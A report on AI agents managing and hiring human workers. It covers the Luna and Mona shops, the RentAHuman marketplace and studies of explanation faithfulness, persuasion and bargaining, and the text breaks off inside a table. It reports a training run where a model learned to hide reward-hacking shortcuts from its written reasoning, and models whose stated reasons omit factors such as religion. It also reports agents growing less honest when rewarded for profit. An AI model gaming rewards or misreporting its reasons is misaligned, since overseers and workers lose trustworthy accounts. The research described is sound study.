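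Luna's poor memory helped this worker for a while, but it might not help others, because an agent that loses track of a rule about lateness can just as easily lose track of one that protects workers, such as a rule about rest breaks or overtime. Gig platforms pose a different problem because they enforce bad rules reliably.

### Would another model have fired the worker?

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models recommended it more consistently. The lab later tested GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for telling people what they want to hear, and it recommended dismissal in 20 percent of runs.

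With only three runs per model, a model that recommends dismissal half the time would still recommend it in all three runs one time in eight. The replays also cover only one worker, who had an unusually bad record. But the gap between never recommending dismissal and always recommending it is wide enough to suggest that the choice of model matters. If so, an owner who switches to a newer model could make the workplace stricter without changing the handbook.

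This helps make sense of the company's two public comments on ruthlessness. Petersson said Luna's behavior in the experiment did not show that an AI boss would be more ruthless than a human one. He also told the magazine Inc., in remarks Barmann quotes, that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", which is a prediction about Luna's successors. The replays offer some support for that prediction, although firing someone who is late for three quarters of their shifts is not very ruthless.

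The models were much less strict about hiring. Luna wanted to replace the worker with a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview and changed jobs often. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person, treating the job changes as a sign of broad experience. When the lab reminded them of the trouble with the previous worker, they asked to check references first in 18 of the 21. Luna could not reach any of the references, but it still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The candidate did not get the job, because the lab insisted on at least one confirmed reference.

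In both decisions, Luna and the other models reacted sensibly to facts they were given, but often did not look for missing facts or act on their absence. A missing reference is easy to overlook because the agent receives no message about it.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

Mona runs on Google's Gemini model and manages everything at Andon Café except making and serving the coffee. It hired one barista after a 30-minute interview. In *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a report from the news agency AFP carried by Nova News, the barista said that the pay was good but that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, did not remember holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Andon Labs told AFP that examining such problems was part of the experiment and that it would have intervened if Mona had set a low salary.

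In an earlier post, Andon Labs reported that Luna and Mona had together approved all 26 requests for time off they received. But if the agent later fails to account for an approval when it plans the week, the employee has to remind it or miss the holiday.

Mona made other planning mistakes. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver could not get in, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of the egg order and of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas showed customers Mona's strangest orders.

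Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Some of the spending was probably on one-off opening costs, so the figures do not show how much the café lost on an ordinary day.

It is unclear how serious any of this was for the staff. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in the database of AI incidents, is inconsistent on this point. Its AI-written summary states that no direct harm has yet occurred, but the explanation below it states that the system directly led to violations of labor rights and harmed an employee's well-being. The barista's complaints suggest something in between. Messages at night and unpaid expenses were real burdens, but he had a good salary and could raise the problems with the people who ran the experiment.

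### Trials that compare AI managers with human ones

Neither shop was matched with a similar one run by a human, so it is hard to tell which problems came from the AI and which are common in any new business. Controlled trials can separate the two, but so far they have tested only small parts of a manager's job.

The BBC reported on a trial that compared an AI manager, a human manager and the two working together. Workers planned their day in advance 44 percent of the time under the AI, 45 percent under the human and 72 percent under both. The trial was small and covered one type of worker, so the one-point difference between the AI and the human means nothing. The increase to 72 percent is more interesting, but it may have happened simply because workers with two managers got more reminders. Planning the day is also only a proxy for the work it is supposed to improve.

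In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Hao Cui and Taha Yasseri put people in teams of three and gave each team a human or AI manager that chose the best performer for an extra award. They presented the managers as male, female or of unspecified gender. At first, participants had no strong preference for any type. After the award, winners rated their manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy than losers did. Winners were more positive about male managers, and losers were especially negative about female AI managers.

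The experiment was short and the manager made only one kind of decision, so it cannot show how people would feel after six months. But it does give reason to be cautious about the friendly reviews of Luna. One employee told the Times that Luna checked in often and had a kind tone. Another told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had", under a boss he described as "a damn near non-entity". Luna had chosen to hire both of them, and the second spoke after a colleague had lost their job and he had kept his.

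These trials and the Alibaba warehouse experiment, in which workers preferred to get their lists from a machine, each tested a single task that lasted minutes or was the same every day. Luna and Mona did reasonably well at tasks like that, including writing a handbook and answering messages, but failed to keep track of commitments over weeks, an ability none of the trials measured.

### How far the shops resemble gig work

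Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the staff of Andon Market and guarantees their pay and full legal protection. In its launch post, quoted by Fortune (2026), the lab promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added, "For now." When Luna's mistakes closed the shop for three days, the lab bore the loss. Gig workers' contracts would have made them bear it, so the shop lacked one of the most likely causes of harm in gig work.

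The agents were also under little pressure. Luna's only goal was to make a profit, but it had not made one by August, and the lab says it never expected one. An ordinary owner who had lost $13,000 in a few weeks might have told the agent to cut wages or send people home on quiet days. Nobody has yet published a case of an agent managing employees for an owner who needed the money.

The lab could also read everything the agents wrote, and Petersson said it would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical. The lab could not rely on the model to set its own limits. Petersson complained to Sources, in *What happens when AI runs a store*, that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave, says nothing about AIs employing humans. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs, and a company that builds its reputation by finding AI failures has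 no reason to hide them. The embarrassing stories are therefore probably true, but the lab may have picked the most entertaining ones.

Most of those failures came from incompetence. Uber's prompts to keep driving served Uber, but Mona's messages at night did nothing for the café. Mona probably sent them then because nothing in its instructions or tools made it wait until morning. The messages still disturbed the barista, but his problem is easier to solve than the drivers'. The café could hold messages until 8 a.m. with very little downside, while Uber would lose drivers at busy times if it stopped sending its prompts. Mistakes like Mona's should become rarer as models improve, but more capable agents would also be better at carrying out what their owners want, including things that are bad for the staff.

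Of everyone at Andon Market, the painter was in the position closest to a gig worker's. Luna found the painter on Yelp and hired them for a single job, and the lab's promises to its employees did not cover contractors. The painter finished the mural but asked NBC News not to print their name, fearing that Luna might retaliate.

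## What happens when AI agents hire strangers for single tasks?

Luna found its muralist on Yelp, a site for human customers. RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026, is a marketplace for AI agents that need a person for a single job, such as collecting a package. Hundreds of thousands of people have signed up, but there is little evidence that many of them have earned anything. The site is still a useful example because its workers can know even less about their jobs than gig workers do. An Uber driver knows that the job is to take a passenger somewhere, but someone who does one errand for an agent may not know what the errand is for or that software ordered it.

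### How an agent hires someone

Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the platform's guide for connecting an agent. Together with Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, it shows how a typical hire should work:

1. The agent searches profiles by skill, location and hourly rate.
2. It contacts one person directly or posts a task with a description, a price and the number of people it needs, from 1 to 500.
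3. People apply, and the agent accepts one or more of them.
4. The platform holds the payment in escrow while the worker does the job.
5. The worker sends proof, typically a photo that records the time or place.
6. The agent checks the proof and releases the money. If it is dissatisfied, it can open a dispute, which freezes the money until the platform decides.

The guide's examples include paying someone $35 to collect a package from a post office and paying ten people $75 each to hold signs in Times Square. An agent can register without a human's help, but on a standard account it gets a link to a checkout page, where its owner is expected to pay. The owner could stop a bad hire at this point, but only by reading what the payment is for.

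The guide also describes a protection for jobs that an agent offers to one chosen person. In its example, the worker gets the money two days after the deadline if the agent does nothing, so even an agent as forgetful as Luna would pay its workers.

One of the few hires that a journalist has followed closely went less smoothly. *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human* (Wilkins) describes an agent called Lobsty Klawfman, which offered $270 in March 2026 for someone to release a lobster into the sea. Its anonymous owners said it chose a man in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, from about 70 candidates. He posted photographs, and the agent scolded him publicly because they had agreed on video. The agent could not see either format, so its owners had to describe the images to it. The agent later announced that it had released the money, but the worker wrote that he had spent two days on the job without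 getting paid. The owners suggested that the platform was at fault.

The owners therefore did much of the checking that the agent was supposed to do. Many agents can now read photographs, so this problem is easy to fix, but a photograph shows only what the worker chose to include.

### How many people have found work?

RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its home page but does not say how many jobs people have completed. People with profiles may not be able to work. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (JURIST, 2026) is a lawyer's account of signing up from Iran and learning during registration that paid tasks were not available there.

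Becher reported in March that the site had more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 active tasks. Tani said people had completed more than 5,500 jobs, or about one for every hundred registered workers. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarizes a less favorable account from the German newspaper Die Zeit. A researcher downloaded the platform's data in February and found that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates and that every profile showed zero bookings.

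Artificial Studio sells AI tools and criticizes RentAHuman while promoting its own products, so its summary needs some caution. Both accounts could be right, because Tani's figure is later. The guide also treats bookings and posted tasks as separate ways to hire, so a count of bookings might leave out some jobs. But the 5,500 figure comes from the company itself, which has an interest in looking busy.

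Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, tried to earn money on the site in its second week and described the result in an article republished as Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Rogers asked for $20 an hour, when the default was $50, and then cut the rate to $5. No agent got in touch at either price, according to Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*. Rogers then applied for three tasks:

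- One offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it. Rogers never heard back.
- Another offered $110 for delivering flowers to Anthropic, and the agent accepted Rogers almost immediately. It turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI startup. When Rogers did not reply, the agent sent ten messages within a day and then wrote to his work email.
- The last paid 50 cents for each flyer he put up. Rogers took a cab to collect the flyers, but the contact changed the meeting place during the ride, and the flyers were not ready.

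Rogers earned nothing in two days, as The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* also reports. One person's experience so soon after the launch cannot show what workers earn now. But Rogers, like the drivers in the Uber studies, lost time and travel money when a job went wrong. The agent's repeated messages were a new problem, since Uber's app didn't repeat an offer that a driver had let run out.

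Many of the early tasks were stunts. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions $100 for holding a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. RentAHuman has since looked for more practical work. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, lists uses that include collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. The site now also invites people to post tasks, so the one hiring is not necessarily an AI.

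### What 303 listings show

The best data on the marketplace come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 task listings publicly visible on February 20, 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Listings posted through programming interfaces | 99 (32.7%) |
| Listings labelled as posted by a human | 300 |
| Median price per worker | $25 |
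| Listings that paid less than $10 | 37.5% |
| Tasks that workers could do remotely | 91.7% |
| Median number of applications per listing | 29 |

The paper reports a total of about 51,000 applications, but the figures in one of its tables add up to only about 30,000. Workers were plentiful on either count. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, because some asked for hundreds of people. The site's home page also showed 12,049 as its total number of "bounties", the site's word for tasks, so the 11,300 tasks that Becher reported a few weeks later may also have been places for workers, spread over far fewer listings.

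A programming interface lets software use a service without clicking through its web pages. All 99 listings posted this way were labeled "human", so workers could not reliably tell what kind of employer they had. Luna, by comparison, told applicants who asked that it was an AI.

But a listing posted by software does not necessarily come from an autonomous agent. A person can write a task and use a short program to post it, or can approve each step an agent takes. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. A program very likely posted those, but the timing does not show who thought of the tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7 percent a lower bound because software can also operate the ordinary website. That is reasonable for the share of listings that software posted, but the share that agents came up with on their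 own could be much smaller.

The escrow system does not protect people who do the work before a customer accepts them. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no record of an accepted worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some customers get what they want from applicants and never accept or pay them. To test this, one of them applied to a listing for Instagram followers, followed the page, sent a screenshot and never heard back. A single test cannot show how common this is, and some customers may have closed listings they no longer needed.

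### Abuse and simple screening

Some listings sought help with fraud, impersonation or fake activity on social media. Mehta and Deshkumar labelled the listings independently and agreed on most. They then wrote seven simple screening rules, based on features such as keywords and price, and applied them to all 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, and the researchers considered 51 of those abusive and one harmless.

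This result probably makes screening look better than it is. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so they already knew what the rules had to catch. They also classed two borderline cases as abuse after the rules had flagged them. The paper's six categories of abuse contain only 35 listings in total, so it is unclear what the others were. A fairer test would apply the same rules to the next month's listings. Even so, rules this simple cost very little to run, and the platform appeared to have no screening at the time.

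This kind of abuse also occurs when humans do the hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for human customers, involved abuse. The share on RentAHuman was between 12 and 17 percent, depending on which of their paper's totals is right, but the two studies may have defined abuse differently.

Some of the listings the researchers counted look innocent. Seven asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours, which a company that keeps an online map up to date might want. Mehta and Deshkumar worried about what else an automated system for checking facts could do, but neither they nor the people making the calls could tell from the listings what this one was for.

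### When workers cannot see the purpose

An agent can divide a project into jobs so small that none of them shows what the project is. Suppose the owner of a bakery chain tells an agent to find a site for a new branch in a small town, and the agent hires four strangers.

| What the worker does | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Counts the people who pass a corner between 7 and 9 a.m. | How many customers might walk by |
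| Photographs the price list at the bakery on Elm Street | What the local competitor charges |
| Visits the same bakery at 4 p.m. and notes what has sold out | What customers want but cannot get |
| Measures the front of an empty shop | Whether the chain's sign would fit |

A worker hired to photograph the Elm Street bakery's price list might be a friend of the baker who would refuse to help a competitor. Because the task doesn't mention a competitor, the friend takes the photograph. There is nothing wrong with opening a bakery, but JURIST makes the same argument about harmful projects, where a worker's refusal might have protected someone.

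If one person in ten would object to the project, and the agent explained it to all four workers, there would be a 34 percent chance that at least one refused. Without the explanation, nobody would have a reason to refuse.

Refusing would rarely stop the project anyway, because the agent could hire someone else. Suppose the agent explains the project to 29 applicants, the median number for a task in Mehta and Deshkumar's data. Even if nine people in ten would refuse on principle, the chance that all 29 would refuse is only about 5 percent. Workers who do not know the purpose also cannot warn anyone, which may be the bigger loss. The baker's friend could have told the baker about the plan, but a worker who knows only that they measured a shop front has nothing to report.

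Workers who know the purpose of a task can also catch mistakes. The baristas at Andon Café objected to Mona's egg order because they knew the café had no stove. A stranger hired to deliver the eggs would have had no reason to question the order.

The bakery chain's owner knows the goal but may never read the four tasks, while each worker knows one task and not the goal. In that case, only the agent has seen the goal and all four tasks, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible if the tasks add up to something illegal. JURIST points out that any competent assistant can split a goal into errands, but that an agent can produce hundreds of them in the time it takes a person to write an email.

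So far this is an argument about what agents could do, not a documented pattern. The closest example in Mehta and Deshkumar's data is an account, apparently connected to a programmer's code editor, that posted seven software and design tasks. Splitting up a project also creates work for the agent, which has to write instructions for each piece, check the results and fit them together. Some jobs cannot be divided without losing the judgment that makes them worth doing. An agent could often explain the purpose in one sentence, but it may leave that sentence out because the worker can do the task without it, without meaning to hide anything.

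### Mechanical Turk had some of the same problems

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, or "crowdwork", were already doing small jobs without knowing what they were for. The Atlantic (2018) interviewed a 29-year-old in Ohio who spent 30 hours a week on it and calculated that she made $4 to $5 an hour. Her tasks included surveys and pressing the "z" key whenever a blue triangle appeared, which gives a worker no way to know what the task is meant to find out. Mehta and Deshkumar also cite Gray and Suri's 2019 book *Ghost Work*, which describes workers who are hidden behind seemingly automated systems and cannot see the purpose of their tasks.

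Companies and researchers split up that work themselves, which took time and skill. At least one person usually knew how the pieces fit together and could have answered a worker's question. An agent does much of the splitting, so no person has to think the whole project through.

Reviews of customers may also be less useful to workers on RentAHuman. Mechanical Turk workers could use Turkopticon to review customers and warn each other about bad ones. Such reviews depend on customers keeping the same name. Mehta and Deshkumar found one RentAHuman account that had used three names for 20 listings, and the site's guide explains how an agent can create several identities, switch between them and delete them.

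Errands in the physical world give workers more clues about a task's purpose than a triangle on a screen does. Someone sent to measure an empty shop can at least guess that somebody wants to rent it. In RentAHuman's first weeks, though, workers could do most of its tasks remotely, so the site was closer to Mechanical Turk than its slogans about bodies suggested.

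## Would a manager that can explain itself leave workers better informed?

If an AI agent hires someone to photograph a price list, the worker can at least ask the agent what the photograph is for. The answer may be useful, especially if the worker can check it. The agent's explanation of why it made a decision is less reliable. The conversation also gives the agent a chance to persuade the worker and to learn things about the worker that no platform recorded.

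### The case for a manager that answers

Many complaints in the gig studies come from people who had nobody to ask. Freelancers could not find out why their scores had fallen, and an Uber driver wondered whether refusing two trips had caused the lull in requests that followed. An AI agent could answer such questions at any hour, in the worker's own language, at little cost to the owner. It could also consider objections. If a courier fined for a late delivery wrote that the restaurant was 20 minutes behind, an agent with access to the restaurant's records could check this and cancel the fine.

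Workers could also tell an agent what they need. *A Bottom-Up End-User Intelligent Assistant Approach to Empower Gig Workers* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver who looked after someone at home and wanted to stay nearby, and drivers of hybrid cars, which use less fuel on local streets than on highways. The platforms' software gave these drivers no way to state such preferences, but an agent could account for them after reading one sentence.

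De Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*, showed 236 crowdworkers five statements that the researchers considered myths. One was that gig workers who do the same work for the same hours earn the same pay. All but nine agreed with at least one statement. Those who agreed then read a counterargument, and their agreement fell whether experts or an AI had written it.

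How many people were wrong is debatable, because one of the "myths", that gig workers have the flexibility to make a living at convenient hours, is true for some of them. People may also lower their ratings to please researchers who have just argued with them. But the study suggests that a short written explanation can change what workers believe about their conditions. The researchers wanted workers to know about the drawbacks of gig work, whereas a manager may prefer that they don't.

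Even if an agent answers every question, workers have to know what to ask. Luna, for example, told applicants that it was an AI only if they raised the subject. Single answers can also hide a pattern. Suppose a worker asks why they have to work this Sunday, and the agent replies that two colleagues had already asked for the day off. That may be true every week, yet the worker may never learn that they have worked nine of the last ten Sundays. Seeing the whole rota would help them more than another explanation. In their 2026 interviews, Lee and colleagues found that people whose work an AI system directed needed ways to inspect, challenge and discuss its patterns over time, though only five of the 16 people they interviewed were directed by one.

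### Does the stated reason match the real one?

An explanation can sound convincing without being accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls an explanation "plausible" if it persuades people and "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer. If an agent tells a worker that a shift went to someone else because of that person's experience, the explanation is faithful only if experience affected the choice.

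Researchers can test whether a model's explanation omits something that affected its decision by changing one detail and seeing whether the decision changes. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* with seven models that screened job, loan and university applications. They looked for details that affected decisions but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

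In one test, researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where its decision changed. In one example, it called the same level of debt too high in one version of the application and acceptable in the other. In a hiring test, some models favored women, or applicants with names associated with Black people, by about three to five points, usually without giving this as a reason.

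These effects are small, and the models date from 2025. In many other cases the models' explanations did mention the detail. But a rejected applicant who read only the explanation could not tell whether it had left out a detail that affected the decision.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether an employee was likely to leave, based on details like salary, overtime and length of service. Five other AI models then tried to predict each model's answer about a slightly different employee, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its first answer.

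The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes. If the observers predict correctly 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, their error rate falls from 30 to 21 percent, so the score is 30 percent. Across the 18 models, scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The explanations were therefore informative, but most of the errors remained. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly, with a rate of about 7 percent for the most advanced models.

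The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. An explanation can name the main reasons for a decision and still leave out a smaller one, such as the applicant's gender. Leaving that reason out hardly affects an observer's predictions, but it may be the one the applicant needs to know.

Researchers disagree about whether models can know their own reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models have no access to the internal processes that produce their answers. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behavior better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves, though it is far from complete.

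For a worker, the most useful explanation is often one that names something to fix. An agent might tell an applicant that their profile doesn't mention a driving license, and if that is the real obstacle, adding the license should help. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this with small models that chose between possible answers to trivia questions. When a model's stated reason for rejecting an answer was that the answer's profile lacked a certain fact, Rastogi added the fact and asked again.

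About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. When the fact was missing, adding it changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did in one set of tests, but not clearly in two others. Larger models may do better, and results on trivia answers may not apply to job applicants. Still, a worker who got a false complaint could spend money on a course they did not need, much as Rahman's freelancers changed their behavior to suit a score they did not understand.

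### A penalty that hid the problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An owner who distrusts the explanation an agent gives workers might read this reasoning instead. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned against taking such reasoning at face value.

A training run at Google shows how a model's written reasoning can become less informative. Developers train models by scoring their work, and models sometimes find shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task properly. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

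Words about shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring system did not have access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

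An owner could make the same mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent gives fewer shifts to a pregnant worker and says so in its reasoning, and the owner has it retrained to avoid such statements. The statements may disappear while the worker still gets fewer shifts, and the owner would then be less likely to notice the problem. It would be safer to penalize the unfair schedule in training and not the reasoning.

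### Does conversation inform workers or persuade them?

Gig platforms already send drivers messages encouraging them to keep working, but drivers can't reply with objections. An AI agent trying to fill a Saturday shift can respond to each objection, and experiments suggest that this makes a difference.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 adults in the UK. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more. Models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, but this instruction also made some of them less accurate. With it, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

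A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while elite debaters moved them by 8.3. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more.

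Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relationship to how many of a persuader's claims were wrong, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A worker could therefore leave a conversation feeling better informed while believing more false things.

Workplaces differ from these experiments in ways that could weaken the effect. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys who talked to a stranger, usually about politics. They had little at stake and no easy way to check what they heard. A worker who is told that Saturday tips average $40 will trust the agent less after making $15 that Saturday. Claims about other workers or the owner's finances are harder to check, so they are the most likely to mislead.

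Other differences could make persuasion more effective at work. The agent may control the worker's next shift, which gives the worker a reason to agree regardless of the argument. Persuasion at work also does not need to last. The effect of AI on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a worker who agrees on Tuesday to work on Saturday only needs to stay persuaded for a few days. The donation experiment is the closest to a workplace because people made a single decision that cost them money, although giving away a few pence is much easier than giving up a day off.

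An owner who wanted to inform workers without pressuring them could keep the agent's messages short. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages in the 2026 experiments, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it.

### What the agent learns from the worker

In the 2025 experiments, having information about a person made the AI less than one point more persuasive. That information could be more useful for setting pay. A platform has to infer how badly someone needs work from the offers they accept, but a worker might tell an agent that their rent is due on Friday.

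People share such things readily with a sympathetic chatbot. In a randomized trial with 502 people, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, compared ordinary chatbots with ones secretly instructed to collect personal information. The most effective chatbots offered empathy, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality, and participants considered them almost as safe as the ordinary ones. The researchers had expected giving useful answers first and then asking questions to work best.

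These chatbots had instructions to collect information, and most managers would not give such instructions. But a worker who needs a different shift has to explain why, and an agent that stores the conversation will have the explanation when it next makes an offer. If the worker mentions a sick child, the agent could use that to offer a better schedule or a lower wage.

Suppose an errand is worth $60 to the owner, and a worker who needs rent money would do it for $25. Any price in between leaves both better off, and $42.50 would split the gain equally. If the agent has learned the worker's limit and keeps the owner's limit secret, it could offer $28, and the worker might accept. This would be a more direct version of the personalized pay that Dubal suspects platforms of using.

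So far, experiments do not show that AI agents are good at profiting from knowing more than the other side. For *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI agents bargain over cheap groceries. In some trials, only one side knew both the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay. With all five models, the less-informed side got most of the gain, the opposite of what economic theory predicts. When only the seller knew both limits, a buyer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70 percent of the gain. The less-informed side opened with an ambitious price, and the other side made concessions.

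The informed agents rarely told outright lies, but they often made misleading statements, such as calling a price with a large markup fair, so honesty does not explain why they lost. When the researchers trained agents to make more money, the agents got better deals and became less honest. An owner's agent could change in the same way if its developer rewarded it for cutting labor costs.

Comparisons with people suggest that AI models bargain fairly gently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people made concessions for fairness, while language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), summarizing other research, reports that AI agents were more likely than people to reach a deal, but that this could increase inequality. None of these experiments had an AI bargain over pay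 with a worker whose circumstances it knew. An owner can avoid the problem by having the agent publish a price before it talks to anyone and pay that price to whoever does the job.

### When the owner does not know the reason either

On a gig platform, the company usually has the facts that workers lack. An AI agent spreads them differently.

| | Gig platform | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker can find out | Their own jobs and pay, but often not the formula or the customer's price | Whatever the agent tells them, which may be wrong or incomplete |
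| What the software records | Locations, times, ratings and refusals | Much the same if it has the tools, plus anything workers write to it |
| What the company or owner can find out | The formula, the data on all workers and the results of its experiments | The goal, the spending and the messages, but not always why the agent gave an order |

The last entry in the table is new. If Uber wanted to know why a driver got a certain fare, its engineers could examine the formula and the data that went into it. Machine learning would make this harder, but the engineers would still know what the software was deciding and from what data. An AI agent may have made up its rule shortly before applying it, so an owner who asks why it canceled someone's shift gets the same kind of explanation the worker would get, with the same risk that it is wrong.

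This also affects what workers can learn from a human. A worker who does not believe the agent may go to the owner, but the owner can only forward the agent's answer. Lee and colleagues interviewed bank staff who were already in this position because they had to explain loan decisions that software had made. A legal right to an explanation does not help much if the person who has to provide it is guessing.

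Owners could learn more by replaying a decision with one fact removed, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, than by asking the agent to explain it. If a worker suspects they lost a shift because they mentioned a sick child, the owner could delete the message from a copy of the agent's records. The owner would then run the decision many times with each version, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the worker got the shift in 40 of 50 replays without the message and 15 of 50 with it, the message very likely affected the decision, whatever reason the agent gave.

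This test takes little effort, but it works only if the owner has kept a copy of all the information the agent had. A worker cannot run it without the owner's help.

### Workers with assistants of their own

Workers could also use AI themselves. An assistant could check the managing agent's claims against a worker's own records, point out that the worker has worked nine Sundays out of ten, or negotiate for them without revealing that they need the money for rent.

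Li and colleagues proposed something like this in 2022. Each worker's phone would run an assistant that read the offers on the screen and shared them with other workers' assistants. Together, the assistants could estimate demand and pay, and recommend jobs that fit each worker's priorities. The platform would not have to cooperate. Driver's Seat, a cooperative, had already tried a simpler app that pooled drivers' data to show them the best times and platforms to work, although it relied on selling the data to others.

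The proposal rests on interviews with six drivers and two sessions with labor organizers in Chicago. These show that some drivers wanted such a tool, but they don't show that it would raise drivers' pay. Such a tool would also be harder to build for work that agents assign. Thousands of Uber drivers do similar trips, so their records are easy to compare, whereas an agent may hire someone for an errand that nobody has done before.

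The bargaining experiments offer mixed evidence about how well an assistant would negotiate. The less-informed side did surprisingly well against an untrained agent, which is encouraging because workers seldom know what a job is worth to the owner. But assistants also make basic mistakes. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept deals that would have cost it money, even though it had its own limit. It did this in 8 of 90 negotiations when it had the least information about the other side, in 5 of 90 when it had some, and in none when it had full information. Safeguards blocked all 13 attempts. In a negotiation involving a false claim about costs, a seller rejected a price that would have benefited both sides, and neither side got anything.

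A worker's assistant would need a similar safeguard, such as a minimum hourly rate. That is easy to add, but an agent could still hire someone cheaper. RentAHuman listings get a median of 29 applications each, so an assistant that holds out for a fair price may lose the job. Workers would gain more if their assistants shared what each agent had offered and whether it had paid, because workers could then avoid the worst agents.

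## What changes when the manager pursues a goal instead of applying rules?

An AI agent that chooses how to reach a goal can find more ways to raise whatever its owner measures than a gig platform's fixed rules allow, including ways that leave workers worse off. Economists described the underlying problem long before AI agents or gig platforms existed.

### When an employer can measure only part of a job

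In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, rewarding those parts more strongly can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests do not measure.

In a simple version of the model, a courier divides effort between speed, which the employer measures and rewards, and care, which it does not. The courier does best by choosing this much care:

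care = (a − kb) / (1 − k²)

Here, b is the reward for each unit of speed, and a is what a unit of care is worth to the courier without any reward, because careful riders get hurt less. The number k, between 0 and 1, shows how much harder effort on one part makes the other. A higher reward for speed therefore reduces care. The formula for speed is the same with a and b swapped. If a is 6 and k is 0.5, the courier chooses as follows:

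| Reward for speed (b) | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
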